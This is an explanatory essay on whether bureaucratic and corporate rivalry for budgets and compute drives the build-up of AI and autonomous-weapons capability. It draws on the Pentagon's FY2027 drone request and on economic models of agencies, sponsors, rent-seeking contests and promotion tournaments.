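# How Competition for Budgets and Influence Drives the Build-up of AI Capability

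## What the claim is: agencies, budgets and AI programmes

Government agencies and companies that develop artificial intelligence compete with one another for money, computing capacity and influence over policy. That competition may itself make AI programmes grow, regardless of what foreign opponents do or what users need. A budget request from April 2026 gives this idea some support. The Pentagon asked Congress for up to $54.6 billion in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops and tests drones and other uncrewed systems. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had received the year before, and apparently the biggest one-year rise for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

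The office may be growing because the Pentagon is responding to a threat, if potential enemies are building such weapons. The Pentagon may also be meeting a need of its own troops. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that drone-on-drone fighting in Ukraine had revealed a capability that US forces must learn to use. Or the growth may come from inside the government, where offices, armed services and their allies in Congress gain from a larger programme and lose when a rival claims the mission first. Another possibility is that money is moving from several offices into one, which would increase that office's budget without necessarily increasing total spending. The Pentagon told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates uncrewed efforts from across the department, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the group had already absorbed an earlier drone-buying initiative called Replicator.

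### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that rivalry drives a build-up can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

The *shaping claim* is that rivalry changes which programmes a government or firm chooses, though total spending may stay the same. To support it, a researcher would need to find a decision that is better explained by the parties' bargaining strength (who had allies, who could block whom) than by the merits of the options. In the counterfactual without rivalry, the same money would have funded different programmes.

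The *spending claim* is that rivalry raises the *topline*, the total that a funder allows to all the competing units together. One agency's growth does not show that the topline rose, because the money may have come from other agencies' budgets. A rise in the topline from one year to the next does not prove much either, since a war or a richer treasury could produce it. The effect of rivalry is the difference between the topline a government set and the one it would have set, with the same enemies and income, if its agencies had not been competing.

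The *capability claim* is that rivalry leads to capability build-up, meaning growth in what an organisation's AI or weapons programmes can do, as distinct from growth in what it spends on them. This claim needs its own evidence, from tests, from systems in the field and from units that use them, because money can go to duplicate projects, higher prices and software that nobody adopts. But two teams competing under a fixed budget might produce a better system than one team would have built alone, so the capability claim could be true where the spending claim is false.

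A remark from June 2026 illustrates the difference between shaping and spending. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was asking for money from a separate $350 billion bill. He said that if Congress refused, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Spending on autonomous weapons would then grow within a fixed total. If Congress provided the money, the total would grow too. A chart of spending on autonomous weapons would slope upwards in both cases. Neither outcome would show that rivalry was the cause, since Michael may simply believe that cheap drones win wars.

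Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the rivalry, so they rely on indirect evidence. They can compare countries, or compare periods in which one country faced similar threats but its agencies competed more or less fiercely. They can also use archives to trace a single decision and see what an agency asked for before and after its rival moved. But a frightened government may give its agencies more room to compete, which makes it hard to separate the effects of fear and rivalry in the comparisons. Archives preserve the reasons officials gave, and officials seldom write down that they want a missile because another service has one.

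### Three models of a government decision

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained the US blockade of Cuba in October 1962 three times, each time with a different assumption about who acts when a state acts.

In the *unitary-actor* model, a nation behaves like one rational person, with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what would follow from each option. When a strategic problem arises, the nation picks the option that best serves its goals. An analyst using this model explains a weapons programme by finding the goal that made it a reasonable choice. Allison thought that most analysts and most newspaper readers reasoned this way without noticing.

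The *organisational-routine* model treats a government as a loose alliance of large organisations rather than a single person. Each organisation has standing procedures, and leaders can choose only among what these organisations already know how to do, so the best guide to what a government will do tomorrow is what its organisations are doing today. Allison allowed for abrupt change, but only after a major crisis.

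Organisations also protect their own health, which Allison thought they usually measure in people and dollars. His example was the US Air Force, which he said worked to avoid, among other things, a budget that failed to grow, a smaller percentage of the military budget, and encroachment by other services on its missions. President Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 per cent more money but a smaller share of the total. The Air Force protested, which puzzled civilians in the defence secretary's office. Its reaction makes sense if a service cares about its share. Such an agency can see a rival's gain as a loss even when every budget grows, which gives it a reason to ask for more. These requests may enlarge the total or only change how it is divided.

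In the *bargaining* model, a government's action results from bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power, and it may be something none of them wanted. Political scientists call this view *bureaucratic politics*.

Allison used chess to compare the three models. A spectator who sees the moves on a screen, but not who makes them, will assume that a single player is trying to win. After several games he might suspect that separate organisations each move their own pieces by fixed routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over every move. A move of black's rook that loses a knight and gains nothing would be a blunder for a single player, but it may be a success for the official who controls the rook if that piece is now the chief defender on its side of the board.

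The main alternative to the bargaining explanation is the *action-reaction* model, a unitary-actor model in which one state sees an opponent arm, concludes that it has become less safe, and arms in response, and the opponent then does the same. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson expressed the idea as a pair of equations. The model predicts that a country's spending will follow its opponent's after some delay and ease off when the opponent's does, and that each side will develop weapons to counter the other's. The bargaining model would be supported instead by growth that follows events at home, such as a rival service's new mission or a looser budget rule, and by programmes that outlast the threat that justified them.

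The two models are hard to separate in practice. An agency that wants money for its own reasons will point to the foreign opponent because that argument wins funding, so its speeches and planning documents look much the same whichever model is right.

### The path of a US defence budget

Rivalry can enter a US defence budget at several points, and much of the contest between the services is over before Congress sees any figures. In the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the budget cycle typically begins more than two years before the money is spent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department first issues planning guidance that ranks its priorities. Each component, such as the Army or a defence agency, then drafts a five-year plan for its forces, people and funding, and turns the plan's first year into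 a budget estimate. The director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation reviews the plans, while the comptroller reviews the estimates and prepares the request to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*.

The president's request comes next. For fiscal 2027 the White House's Office of Management and Budget put total defence resources at $1.5 trillion. The request does not bind Congress, which handles it in two steps. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write an authorisation act, which sets policy and permits programmes but does not fund them. The two Appropriations Committees write the bills that provide the money. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of these four committees had debated and amended ("marked up") the request by August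 2026. An agency that lost a budget argument inside the Pentagon can try again with a sympathetic committee.

Congress can also provide money outside the yearly appropriations bills through *reconciliation*, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. It had used reconciliation for defence only once before, for $150 billion in 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. For 2027 the administration wanted $350 billion through reconciliation, on top of about $1.15 trillion in the base budget. Only $1 billion of the autonomous-warfare group's money was in the base budget.

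As long as money may be available through reconciliation, outside the annual appropriations bills, a new programme can grow without shrinking others, and the services have less reason to fight it. Without that money, each gain has to come out of another budget line. Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported that in June 2026 Senate appropriators doubted that another defence reconciliation bill would pass. In November, seven weeks into the fiscal year, they had only a draft appropriations bill. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported that the draft cut the request for Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme, and that the committee warned that reliance on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success.

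All this is reason to be careful with budget figures. A budget request records what the executive branch wanted, or thought worth asking for. It is decent evidence of ambition, but poor evidence of spending and almost no evidence of capability.

### When bureaucratic politics matters for AI

Allison's bargaining model became famous, but for a long time few people examined its logic closely. The political scientists Bendor and Hammond (1992) eventually did so in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, and judged it the least precise of Allison's three models.

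Bendor and Hammond began with the idea that presidents must bargain with their subordinates. A president might have to bargain even with people he appointed and can dismiss if they have allies outside the executive branch, above all in Congress, or if they know things he does not. But neither advantage is permanent. A president who pays attention and has several sources of information can overcome much of his ignorance. Bendor and Hammond cited an earlier test of several models by Wilfrid Kohl, who found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely where the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it.

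They also complained that Allison had not properly separated conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs. The distinction matters a great deal for budget rivalry, because a general and an admiral who quarrel about drones may both want to win the next war and disagree only about what will win it. Their quarrel looks like a turf battle and may decide who gets the money, but a desire for money need not be its cause. Better evidence about drones could settle this kind of disagreement, but not a fight over budget shares.

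They also argued that Allison did not explain how a hierarchy affects the politics inside it. They took an example from Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 defence budget. One proposal would have regrouped land, sea and air forces into commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. Schilling thought the main disputes would continue. The Air Force and the Navy would still argue about how to deliver a nuclear strike, but within a single command, while the Air Force's internal argument over tactical and strategic forces would become an argument between two commands. Where a dispute takes place can change who settles it and how. An office that brings together the Pentagon's drone programmes may well move disputes in the same way, and an analyst who looks only for rivalry between services could wrongly conclude that the disputes had ended.

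Bendor and Hammond found that the bargaining model had so many variables, including personality, that they could hardly tell what it excluded. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised Allison's book in 1999, but Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revision left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

Andrew Imbrie, a researcher at Georgetown University and former State Department official, took up this criticism when he applied the theory to AI in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019). He described the fault as "under-specification" and tried to state when bureaucratic politics matters. He gave four conditions:

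- It matters less in a crisis, when agencies defer to the president, and more in periods of relative stability.
- It matters more while officials formulate and carry out a policy than while leaders set the agenda and select among options.
- It matters more when career employees make the decisions than when political appointees do.
- It matters less for the use of force, which holds a leader's attention, and more for the division of scarce resources among competing ends.

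In 2019 all four factors pointed the same way. Neither the United States nor China was making its AI decisions in an immediate crisis. About 20 countries had published AI strategies and now had to turn them into policy. Most leaders knew little about the technology and would rely on career experts. AI also had to compete with other spending for money, and the Pentagon planned to invest less than $1 billion in AI in its 2020 budget request.

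By 2026 Imbrie's conditions were in conflict. Michael, who publicly defended trading conventional weapons for drones, is a political appointee. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new command for autonomous warfare, and Greenberg Traurig connected the plan with lessons from Ukraine and from recent US operations in the Middle East. Under Imbrie's conditions, senior attention and recent fighting should have weakened the bureaucracies' hold. But scarce money still has to be divided, and his theory would still lead us to expect hard bargaining over it. The conditions are useful, but they are not weighted, so we can't tell from them what to expect when they conflict.

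Of the three claims, Imbrie's examples support the shaping claim, because they show organisations influencing what got built, often with less AI as the result. The US Navy declined to turn the X-47B, an experimental drone, into a regular programme, and Imbrie, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, saw bureaucratic politics in that decision. In China he pointed to entrenched interests that had kept the army focused on mechanised land forces, and to state-owned arms makers that guard their turf and budgets. If anything, these cases count against the capability claim, at least where a new system threatens the people who would have to adopt it.

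The competitors in AI include both public bodies and private companies. A country's armed services compete with one another for missions, and its intelligence agencies compete for data and analytical work. Ministries and local governments compete for funds and for the approval of those above them. AI companies compete for customers, investors and government contracts, while the research and product teams inside a company compete for *compute*, the processing capacity they need to train, test and run their models. Each competitor depends on a *sponsor*, the body that grants its budget, such as Congress for the US Army or the executives who allocate processors to a research team. A sponsor's position depends heavily on whether it can see what its money buys or must rely on the applicant's word.

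## Do agencies try to maximise their budgets?

A sponsor that cannot check an agency's costs may pay for far more than it needs. The economist William Niskanen built the best-known economic theory of government agencies on this idea in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), and expanded the theory in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He had analysed military programmes at the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. In his theory, an agency grows too large even without a foreign enemy or a rival agency to push it.

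### A model of the agency and its sponsor

The theory assumes that the head of an agency gains from a larger budget. Niskanen listed what such a person might want: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and ease in managing and changing the agency. He argued that a larger budget brings more of all of these. Even an official who wants only to serve the public needs funds to do it.

A second premise is that the sponsor can see what the agency produces and knows how much it values that output, but only the agency knows the lowest cost of producing it.

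The third premise is that an agency offers a whole programme for a whole budget, which the sponsor can take or leave. A shop that charges one price per item leaves its customers with a gain on every item they value above that price. An agency that sells a single package can charge the most the sponsor would have paid for each item in turn, and so keep all of that gain. Niskanen's example of a "pure" agency of this kind was the Department of Defense, which, unlike the Post Office, doesn't sell its output by the unit.

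The mathematics is short. In the notation of Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, the most that a sponsor would pay for a quantity of output Q is

B = aQ − bQ²

where a is roughly the value of the first unit and b sets how fast the value of further units falls. The lowest cost of producing Q is

C = cQ + dQ²

where c is roughly the cost of the first unit and d sets how fast further units become dearer. The agency wants the largest B it can get, provided that B covers C. If cost were no obstacle it would choose Q = a/2b, where one more unit is worth nothing to the sponsor and the budget peaks. If it can't afford to produce that much, it stops where the budget just covers the cost, at Q = (a − c)/(b + d). The efficient output is the one with the widest gap between value and cost, Q = (a − c)/2(b + d), which is exactly half as much.

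Suppose that an agency fields drone squadrons and that a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, with money in millions of dollars. The sponsor would do best with 20 squadrons, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800, leaving it a surplus of 800. The agency would like 50, where its budget would peak at 2,500, but 50 squadrons cost 3,500. It therefore offers 40, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400, leaving the sponsor no surplus. Output is double the efficient level and the budget is triple. The fortieth squadron costs about 100 and is worth about 20.

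The sponsor would simply ask for 20 squadrons if it knew that they would cost 800. The economist David Friedman describes the agency's deception in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. The agency finds the largest programme that it can produce for slightly less than the programme is worth to the sponsor, then exaggerates the cost of every smaller one. Here it would have to claim that 20 squadrons cost nearly 1,600.

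An auditor would find no waste in this agency. It spends its whole budget on squadrons and fields them as cheaply as it can, but it fields too many. Waste appears only when costs are low. If d were 0.25, the 50 squadrons the agency wants would cost 1,625, but it would still collect 2,500. Niskanen warned that an analyst who looked for the difference should expect no cooperation.

Suppliers also gain if a larger programme bids up the prices of what it buys. In Niskanen's numerical example, they gained nearly three times as much as they would have from a competitive industry. He expected agencies to put a good deal of effort into promotion, with their suppliers' support, and to cite military "requirements" that the sponsor must meet whatever the cost.

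This theory explains an agency's size rather than its growth, as Conybeare (1984) pointed out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*. But it implies that the agency will amplify outside pressure to grow. Suppose a new foreign threat raises a from 100 to 110. The efficient number of squadrons rises by 2.5 and their cost by about 156, while the agency's number rises by 5 and its budget by 525. A budget that jumps after an opponent arms is therefore compatible with both the action-reaction model and a budget-seeking agency, and both could contribute to the same increase.

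### What agency heads want

An agency head may not care much about the total budget, since most of it has to go on output. The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that the head cares about the discretionary part, the money left after the agency has covered its minimum costs. Conybeare explains that the head can't keep this surplus openly, because the sponsor would claim it back, so the head turns it into higher costs through extra staff, shorter hours and better offices.

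In the worked example, such an agency fields 20 squadrons, the efficient number, and charges 1,600 for them. It spends 800 on the squadrons and 800 on itself. The sponsor's surplus is still zero, but the extra money buys no extra capability. Niskanen's agency overspends and overbuilds, while Migué and Bélanger's only overspends. A budget series can't distinguish the two, so it can't show whether an agency has built excess capability.

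Niskanen partly accepted this criticism. In 1975 he named Migué and Bélanger among the critics who had influenced him most, and in his revised model officials could care about income and perquisites as well as the budget. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), he later accepted that some officials are zealots for what their agency produces, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency. The sponsor is not much better off with a zealot, because a zealot for drones would also offer 40 squadrons, the most the sponsor will pay for. Niskanen (1996) called the whole framework clearly incomplete.

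In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy (1985) asked who inside an agency would bother to fight for a larger budget. Everyone in the agency shares the benefits of an increase, whether or not they worked for it, so each official does better to pursue their own interests directly. The most senior officials have the most influence, and they may want interesting work in a small, elite office close to political power. A large agency brings them risks and management problems. Dunleavy's *bureau-shaping* model therefore predicts that senior officials will often hand routine work to other public bodies or to contractors.

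A bureau-shaping official could shrink his own agency without shrinking the programme. If he passes the drones to a contractor and keeps control of strategy, the agency has fewer staff, but the government may spend just as much. The bureau-shaping model is therefore a better objection to Niskanen's account of officials' motives than to the idea that programmes grow.

Morton Halperin, who had served in the Pentagon, raised a different doubt in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He thought each organisation has an *essence*, the dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. Officials fight hard for money that serves the essence but are often indifferent to other work, and they may prefer a smaller budget that they control to a larger one that they don't. A standard example is the US Air Force's early reluctance about long-range missiles, which needed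 no pilots.

James Q. Wilson reached a similar view in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He argued that agency heads often put autonomy, meaning a clear task with few rivals and few constraints, ahead of growth. For example, J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of narcotics work for years because it might have corrupted his agents, even though it would have brought money and staff.

If Halperin and Wilson are right, it is hard to predict how an agency will respond to an offer of money for AI. A service whose leaders think of themselves as pilots or tank commanders may turn down an autonomous system that would enlarge its budget. It may also accept a system it doesn't want in order to stop a rival from taking over its role. The Air Force that Allison describes, which guarded its share of the budget and its missions, fits this account better than Niskanen's.

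### When the sponsor can bargain

Niskanen's prediction of overproduction depends on his weakest premise, the take-it-or-leave-it offer. According to Conybeare, the economist Earl Thompson argued in 1973 that a sponsor can counter such an offer even if it doesn't know the agency's costs. The sponsor knows what the last unit is worth to it and can insist on paying that price for every unit. If the agency offers 40 squadrons and the fortieth is worth 20 to the sponsor, the sponsor pays 800 for all 40. They cost 2,400, so the agency has to offer fewer.

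Miller and Moe built a fuller model along these lines, in which a legislative committee pays a flat price per unit. They thought this was realistic for defence. In a dispute over aircraft for supporting ground troops, Congress had a unit price for each candidate, such as $4.6 million for the Harrier, and a committee could order as many aircraft as it liked.

The result depends on which side has to speak first. If the committee reveals how many squadrons it would buy at each price, the agency quotes 50, the price that brings in the most money, and the committee orders 25. The budget is 1,250 and the true cost is 1,125, so 125 is wasted, but the committee keeps a surplus of 625.

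Suppose the committee conceals its own demand and makes the agency state how many squadrons it would supply at each price. At any price, the agency's budget is largest when it promises as many squadrons as that price will cover, so its best answer reveals its true average cost. The committee then orders 20 squadrons at 40 each and gets the efficient output at cost, even though the head of this agency wants a large budget as much as the head of Niskanen's does.

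| Assumption | Squadrons | Budget | Lowest cost | Sponsor's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and wants the largest budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Agency makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and wants the largest discretionary surplus | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 0 |
| Committee pays a flat unit price and reveals its demand | 25 | 1,250 | 1,125 | 625 |
| Committee pays a flat unit price and hides its demand | 20 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

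Conybeare disagreed about the right output. He put it where the sponsor's demand meets average cost, which here is about 27 squadrons. By his standard 25 would be slightly too few, but 40 is far too many by either standard.

The model has an implication for the Pentagon, whose present budget cycle grew out of the planning-programming-budgeting system, a 1960s reform meant to make spending more rational. Miller and Moe thought such reforms would make overproduction worse, because policymakers who spell out what they want also reveal to agencies how much they would pay for it. A committee that works without a clear plan and keeps its preferences to itself may get a better deal.

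So far we have assumed that the committee wants what the whole legislature wants. That may not hold if the members who care most about a programme get the seats that oversee it. Miller and Moe divided a legislature into three equal groups that pay equal taxes, and gave control of the committee to the group that most wants the programme. The committee needs the votes of the middle group, which can only accept or reject its proposal. If the group in control accounts for two-thirds of total demand and the middle group for the remaining third, output returns to 40 squadrons, whichever side speaks first. Niskanen's result is a special case, and on their account the legislature deserves much of the blame for it.

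But an enthusiastic committee can also leave a programme too small. If the keenest group accounts for nine-tenths of the demand and the middle group for one-tenth, the middle group will refuse anything above 5 squadrons, unless the committee's members can trade votes on other matters for its support. An AI programme that matters a great deal to a few members and hardly at all to the rest could be kept too small in the same way.

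The bargain also depends on what happens if the sponsor says no. Niskanen, like Miller and Moe, assumed that a sponsor that refuses gets nothing. In practice, when Congress can't agree on a new budget, it usually extends the old one for a while. Suppose last year's programme was 10 squadrons for 300. The sponsor would then keep a surplus of 600 if it refused, so even a take-it-or-leave-it offer couldn't push it beyond 30 squadrons. A new office has little or no previous budget for Congress to extend. If Niskanen's result holds anywhere, it is probably in new programmes where the sponsor also doesn't know the costs and has no other supplier.

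### The evidence

No one can observe a sponsor's full valuation of an agency's work, or the lowest cost of doing it, so researchers have tested the theory indirectly. Several estimated how the output of state and local governments varied with the price their sponsors would pay. An agency that maximises its budget should never produce more than the amount at which the budget peaks (50 squadrons in the worked example), because beyond that point it would get more money by producing less.

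Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in output for each 1 per cent change in price. For a budget-maximising agency, it should be at least one, ignoring the sign. Thomas McGuire's 1981 survey found 19 such estimates in three studies, and only 6 were above one. Conybeare concluded that this literature gave the theory little support. Most of the agencies seemed to be producing more than a budget maximiser would, perhaps because their sponsors were pressing them to. McGuire defended the theory by arguing that local sponsors know more and take a larger part in budget decisions than federal ones do. That is plausible, but it means that the tests are weak evidence about a defence ministry.

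There is better evidence for a weaker claim than Niskanen's: that agencies charge more when the sponsor has no alternative supplier. In 1975 Niskanen examined the budgets of merged agencies over time and found that in some cases they received more than they would have separately. In 1979 Robert Deacon compared local governments in the Los Angeles area and found that those that bought services from outside had lower budgets than those that used their own agencies. Conybeare notes, however, that a lower budget can accompany either lower output or, if competition reduces costs, higher output.

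The premise about motives has done worse in a direct test. In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan used surveys to compare the spending preferences of the general public and the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of US federal managers. According to a summary by CronoDAS, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, the managers tended to want less government spending than the public did, even in their own departments' fields. But a manager who says in a survey that the government spends too much may still request a bigger budget when his own office is competing for funds.

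*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, a collection edited by the political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion (1991), is the fullest attempt to judge the theory. Its contributors examined budget outcomes, how officials vote, what they think about policy, how they fare under conservative governments, and whether the theory applies outside America. The Monkey Cage cites the book for its summaries of the first two decades of tests and calls the record mixed. It also explains why a clear result is hard to get. Any test must assume something about how closely the sponsor supervises the agency, so a failed prediction may mean either that officials don't want larger budgets or that sponsors don't grant them. If the theory also allows for officials who want perks or a quiet life, it is compatible with even more outcomes.

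On this evidence, it would be unwise to assume that agencies maximise their budgets. They may well prefer more money to less, other things being equal, but how much they get depends mainly on the sponsor. Niskanen thought that a test on an agency that is the sole producer of its output, such as the Department of Defense, would be especially difficult and probably more important than the other tests. He suggested comparing such an agency with itself at different times, or with its counterparts elsewhere.

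### Competition as a remedy

In Niskanen's model, an agency grows too large because it has no rivals, and he saw competition as a cure. He wanted governments to encourage new agencies, let existing ones take over each other's work, and forbid them to divide the field among themselves. The legislature would then move work to whichever agency performed best for the money. He complained that limits on new agencies and reformers' passion for merging similar ones seemed "diabolically designed to reduce the competition among bureaus". By this reasoning, if Congress is worried about the cost of drones, it should be less alarmed by several offices competing to build them than by a decision to give all the work to one office.

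Niskanen later became more guarded. According to Conybeare, he concluded in 1971 and again in 1979 that competition would make agencies more efficient but would not cure oversupply. Conybeare thought the 1971 argument misleading because it assumed the committee that reviews the budgets had the same interests as the agencies, so the committee would approve as much from two agencies as from one.

Miller and Moe find that the effect of competition between agencies depends on the committee. If the committee is typical of the legislature, competition reveals the agencies' true costs. In the worked example, this cuts the programme from 25 squadrons to 20 and the budget from 1,250 to 800. If the committee is very keen, competition changes nothing, and output stays at 40.

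Private contractors who face the same keen committee are an exception, because competition between them enlarges the programme. A single contractor that knows what the committee will pay holds output down to 20 squadrons to protect its profit. Competing contractors can't do this, so the committee orders about 27 and the budget rises from 1,600 to about 1,960. Competition has this effect only because the committee already wanted a larger programme.

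The claim that rivalry between agencies raises total spending therefore requires an addition to Niskanen's model. For example, the rivals might offer different weapons, so that a sponsor with no fixed total buys both. Or they might compete by persuading the sponsor that it needs more, which is close to the "political advertising" that Conybeare lists among the costs of competition. In the worked example, a lone agency facing a typical committee that reveals its demand gets a budget of 1,250. Two competing agencies that reveal their true costs would get more than that between them only if their lobbying raised *a* from 100 to about 127 or higher. A lone agency would also have to be unwilling to do the same lobbying, and Niskanen expected lone agencies to lobby hard.

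## When rivalry enlarges the total and when it only divides it

Competition between agencies does not raise total spending in Niskanen's model or in Miller and Moe's. It can do so only if another condition holds: each agency may pay for only part of what it requests, lobbying for a share of the money may also raise the total, or a superior may rank officials against one another, so that each needs to outbuild the rest.

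### A shared budget

People who split a restaurant bill equally tend to order more than they would if each paid for their own meal. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) applied this kind of reasoning to legislatures in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*. When a member wins a project for her district, the district gets all of the local benefits, but taxpayers everywhere pay for it. If there are n districts of equal size, her voters pay only 1/n of the cost, so she wants a larger project than she would if they paid for all of it. Economists call this the *law of 1/n*.

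Agencies that draw on one budget may be in a similar position. Suppose four agencies in a department each choose how many AI projects to run. With money again in millions of dollars, each project costs 8, and an agency that has q projects values one more at 12 − q. An agency that paid for its own projects would stop at 4, where another would be worth exactly what it cost. But if the four agencies share every bill equally, a project costs the agency that orders it only 2, so the agency continues until it has 10.

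Together the four agencies order 40 projects at a cost of 320, when 16 projects at a cost of 128 would have been efficient. Each agency's 10 projects are worth 70 to it and its quarter of the bill is 80, so it would have been better off if nobody had run any projects. With 4 projects each, every agency would have gained 8. But an agency that cuts its order from 10 to 4 while the others still order 10 increases its own loss, because it gives up 30 in benefits and saves only 12.

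Unlike Niskanen's agencies, these don't need to hide their costs. The sponsor may know that a project costs 8. The excess arises only if the sponsor grants the requests, though, as a legislature may do if its members vote for one another's projects. Most of the excess appears as soon as two agencies share the bill. Two agencies would order 8 projects each, four would order 10 each, and eight would order 11 each.

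Suppose instead that the sponsor sets a hard topline of 16 projects. The excess disappears, because one agency can gain a project only if another gives one up. But each agency still wants 10, so they fight over shares. An even split produces benefits of 160. If one agency is strong enough to take 10 projects and leave 2 for each of the others, the department still spends 128, but the benefits fall to 136. Rivalry under a hard topline can therefore reduce benefits without raising spending, so the shaping claim can hold even when the spending claim does not.

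A topline of 16 works well here only because the sponsor chose the right number. If the sponsor instead added up the requests and cut them all by a quarter, the agencies would still get 30 projects and would have a good reason to ask for more next time.

Most tests of the law of 1/n compare elected bodies of different sizes. *Spatially Targeted Government Spending and Heterogeneous Constituent Cost Shares* (2009) notes that researchers have found evidence for the law at every level of representative government. But voters who like public spending may also like to have more elected officials, so causation could run the other way. Even if larger bodies did cause higher spending, that would not confirm the law. Crowley (2019) explains in *The Law of 1/n Revisited* that the model predicts less efficient projects as the number of districts grows, and spending can rise for good reasons as well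 as bad ones.

Extending the argument from districts to agencies is also a bit of a stretch. A district's voters pay taxes, but an agency bears the cost of its request only if that request crowds out something else it wants. If it bears no cost, it will ask for 12 projects however few rivals it has. The excess then comes from a sponsor who approves requests too easily and has little to do with rivalry.

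### Tullock's contest

Sometimes agencies compete for a single prize, such as control of a new mission. The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of such contests in 1980. Each contestant spends some effort to win a prize worth R, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's effort. A contestant that spends x while its rivals spend Y can therefore expect to gain

Rx/(x + Y) − x

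A contestant does best when spending one more dollar raises its expected prize by exactly one dollar, which means that RY/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal contestants, Y is (n − 1)x, so each spends R(n − 1)/n² and together they spend R(n − 1)/n.

With a prize of 12, two contestants spend 3 each, or 6 in total. Four contestants spend 9 in total but only 2.25 each, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to try. Adding rivals raises total spending, but the total never reaches the value of the prize.

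Whether that effort adds any capability depends on how the contestants compete. Suppose the prize is a contract for software that controls groups of drones. If the sponsor requires every contestant to submit working software and tests it in the field, the effort goes into capability. Even then, two teams that spend 3 each may well produce better software than four that spend 2.25 each, since all four have to solve the same basic problems. Four teams are better if nobody knows which approach will work and several separate attempts are worth more than one or two well-funded ones. But if the four compete through briefings, commissioned studies and visits to members of Congress, their combined spending of 9 adds no capability. It may even reduce capability if the agencies take staff off their programmes to do the lobbying.

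So far the model has held the budget fixed. Suppose instead that every million dollars an agency spends persuading Congress that drones matter raises the drone budget by half a million, whichever agency eventually gets it. A lone agency would not spend the money, because it would gain only fifty cents for each dollar. An agency with a rival has more reason to spend, because each dollar also improves its chance of winning the whole budget. If each dollar of persuasion adds k dollars to the budget, total effort becomes R(n − 1)/[n(1 − k)]. When k is one half, each agency spends twice as much as it would if the budget were fixed.

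| Agencies competing | Effort by each, fixed prize | Total effort, fixed prize | Total effort, prize grows with persuasion | Final drone budget, prize grows with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 9 | 18 | 21 |

Here rivalry does raise the total budget, from 12 to 18 when a second agency enters and to 21 when there are four. The result depends heavily on k, the amount a dollar of persuasion adds to the budget. If that amount were more than a dollar, a lone agency would lobby as hard as it could even without rivals, much as Niskanen expected. If it were zero, rivals would lobby only over who got the budget. The claim that rivalry raises spending therefore holds only when a dollar of persuasion adds something to the budget, but less than a dollar.

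### Promotion tournaments

Officials compete for jobs as well as money. In a *promotion tournament*, a superior ranks officials against one another and promotes the ones at the top. This suits a superior who can't see how hard each official works, because a good year that lifts every region equally doesn't change the ranking.

Rivalry can also make officials build things they know will lose money. Suppose two mayors are competing for one promotion, worth 10 to the winner, which goes to the mayor of the more impressive city. Each could build a data centre that would lose 3, and each minds that loss as if it were her own. If neither builds, each has an even chance of promotion, worth 5. If only one builds, she gets the job and gains 7 after the loss, while the other gets nothing. If both build, their chances are even again, but the loss leaves each with only 2. Each mayor does better by building,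 whatever the other does, so both cities end up with loss-making data centres and neither mayor has a better chance of promotion than if no one had built.

A cap on the central budget would not necessarily stop cities from building computing capacity, because a mayor may be able to pay with land, bank loans or the money of city-owned companies. She will also respond to whatever her superior can measure. If her superior ranks cities by the computing capacity they install, cities will install plenty of it, but the mayor may have moved on before it becomes clear whether anyone uses the machines.

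Scholars have long used this model to explain China's economic growth. The Communist Party appoints the leaders of provinces and cities, so it can compare their results and promote accordingly. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, found that between 1979 and 1995 top provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts when their provinces did better economically. That does not quite establish a tournament, because the party might reward growth without ranking anyone. There is some evidence of ranking among city leaders between 2000 and 2018, whose chances of promotion rose with their own city's economic performance and fell when neighbouring cities did well.

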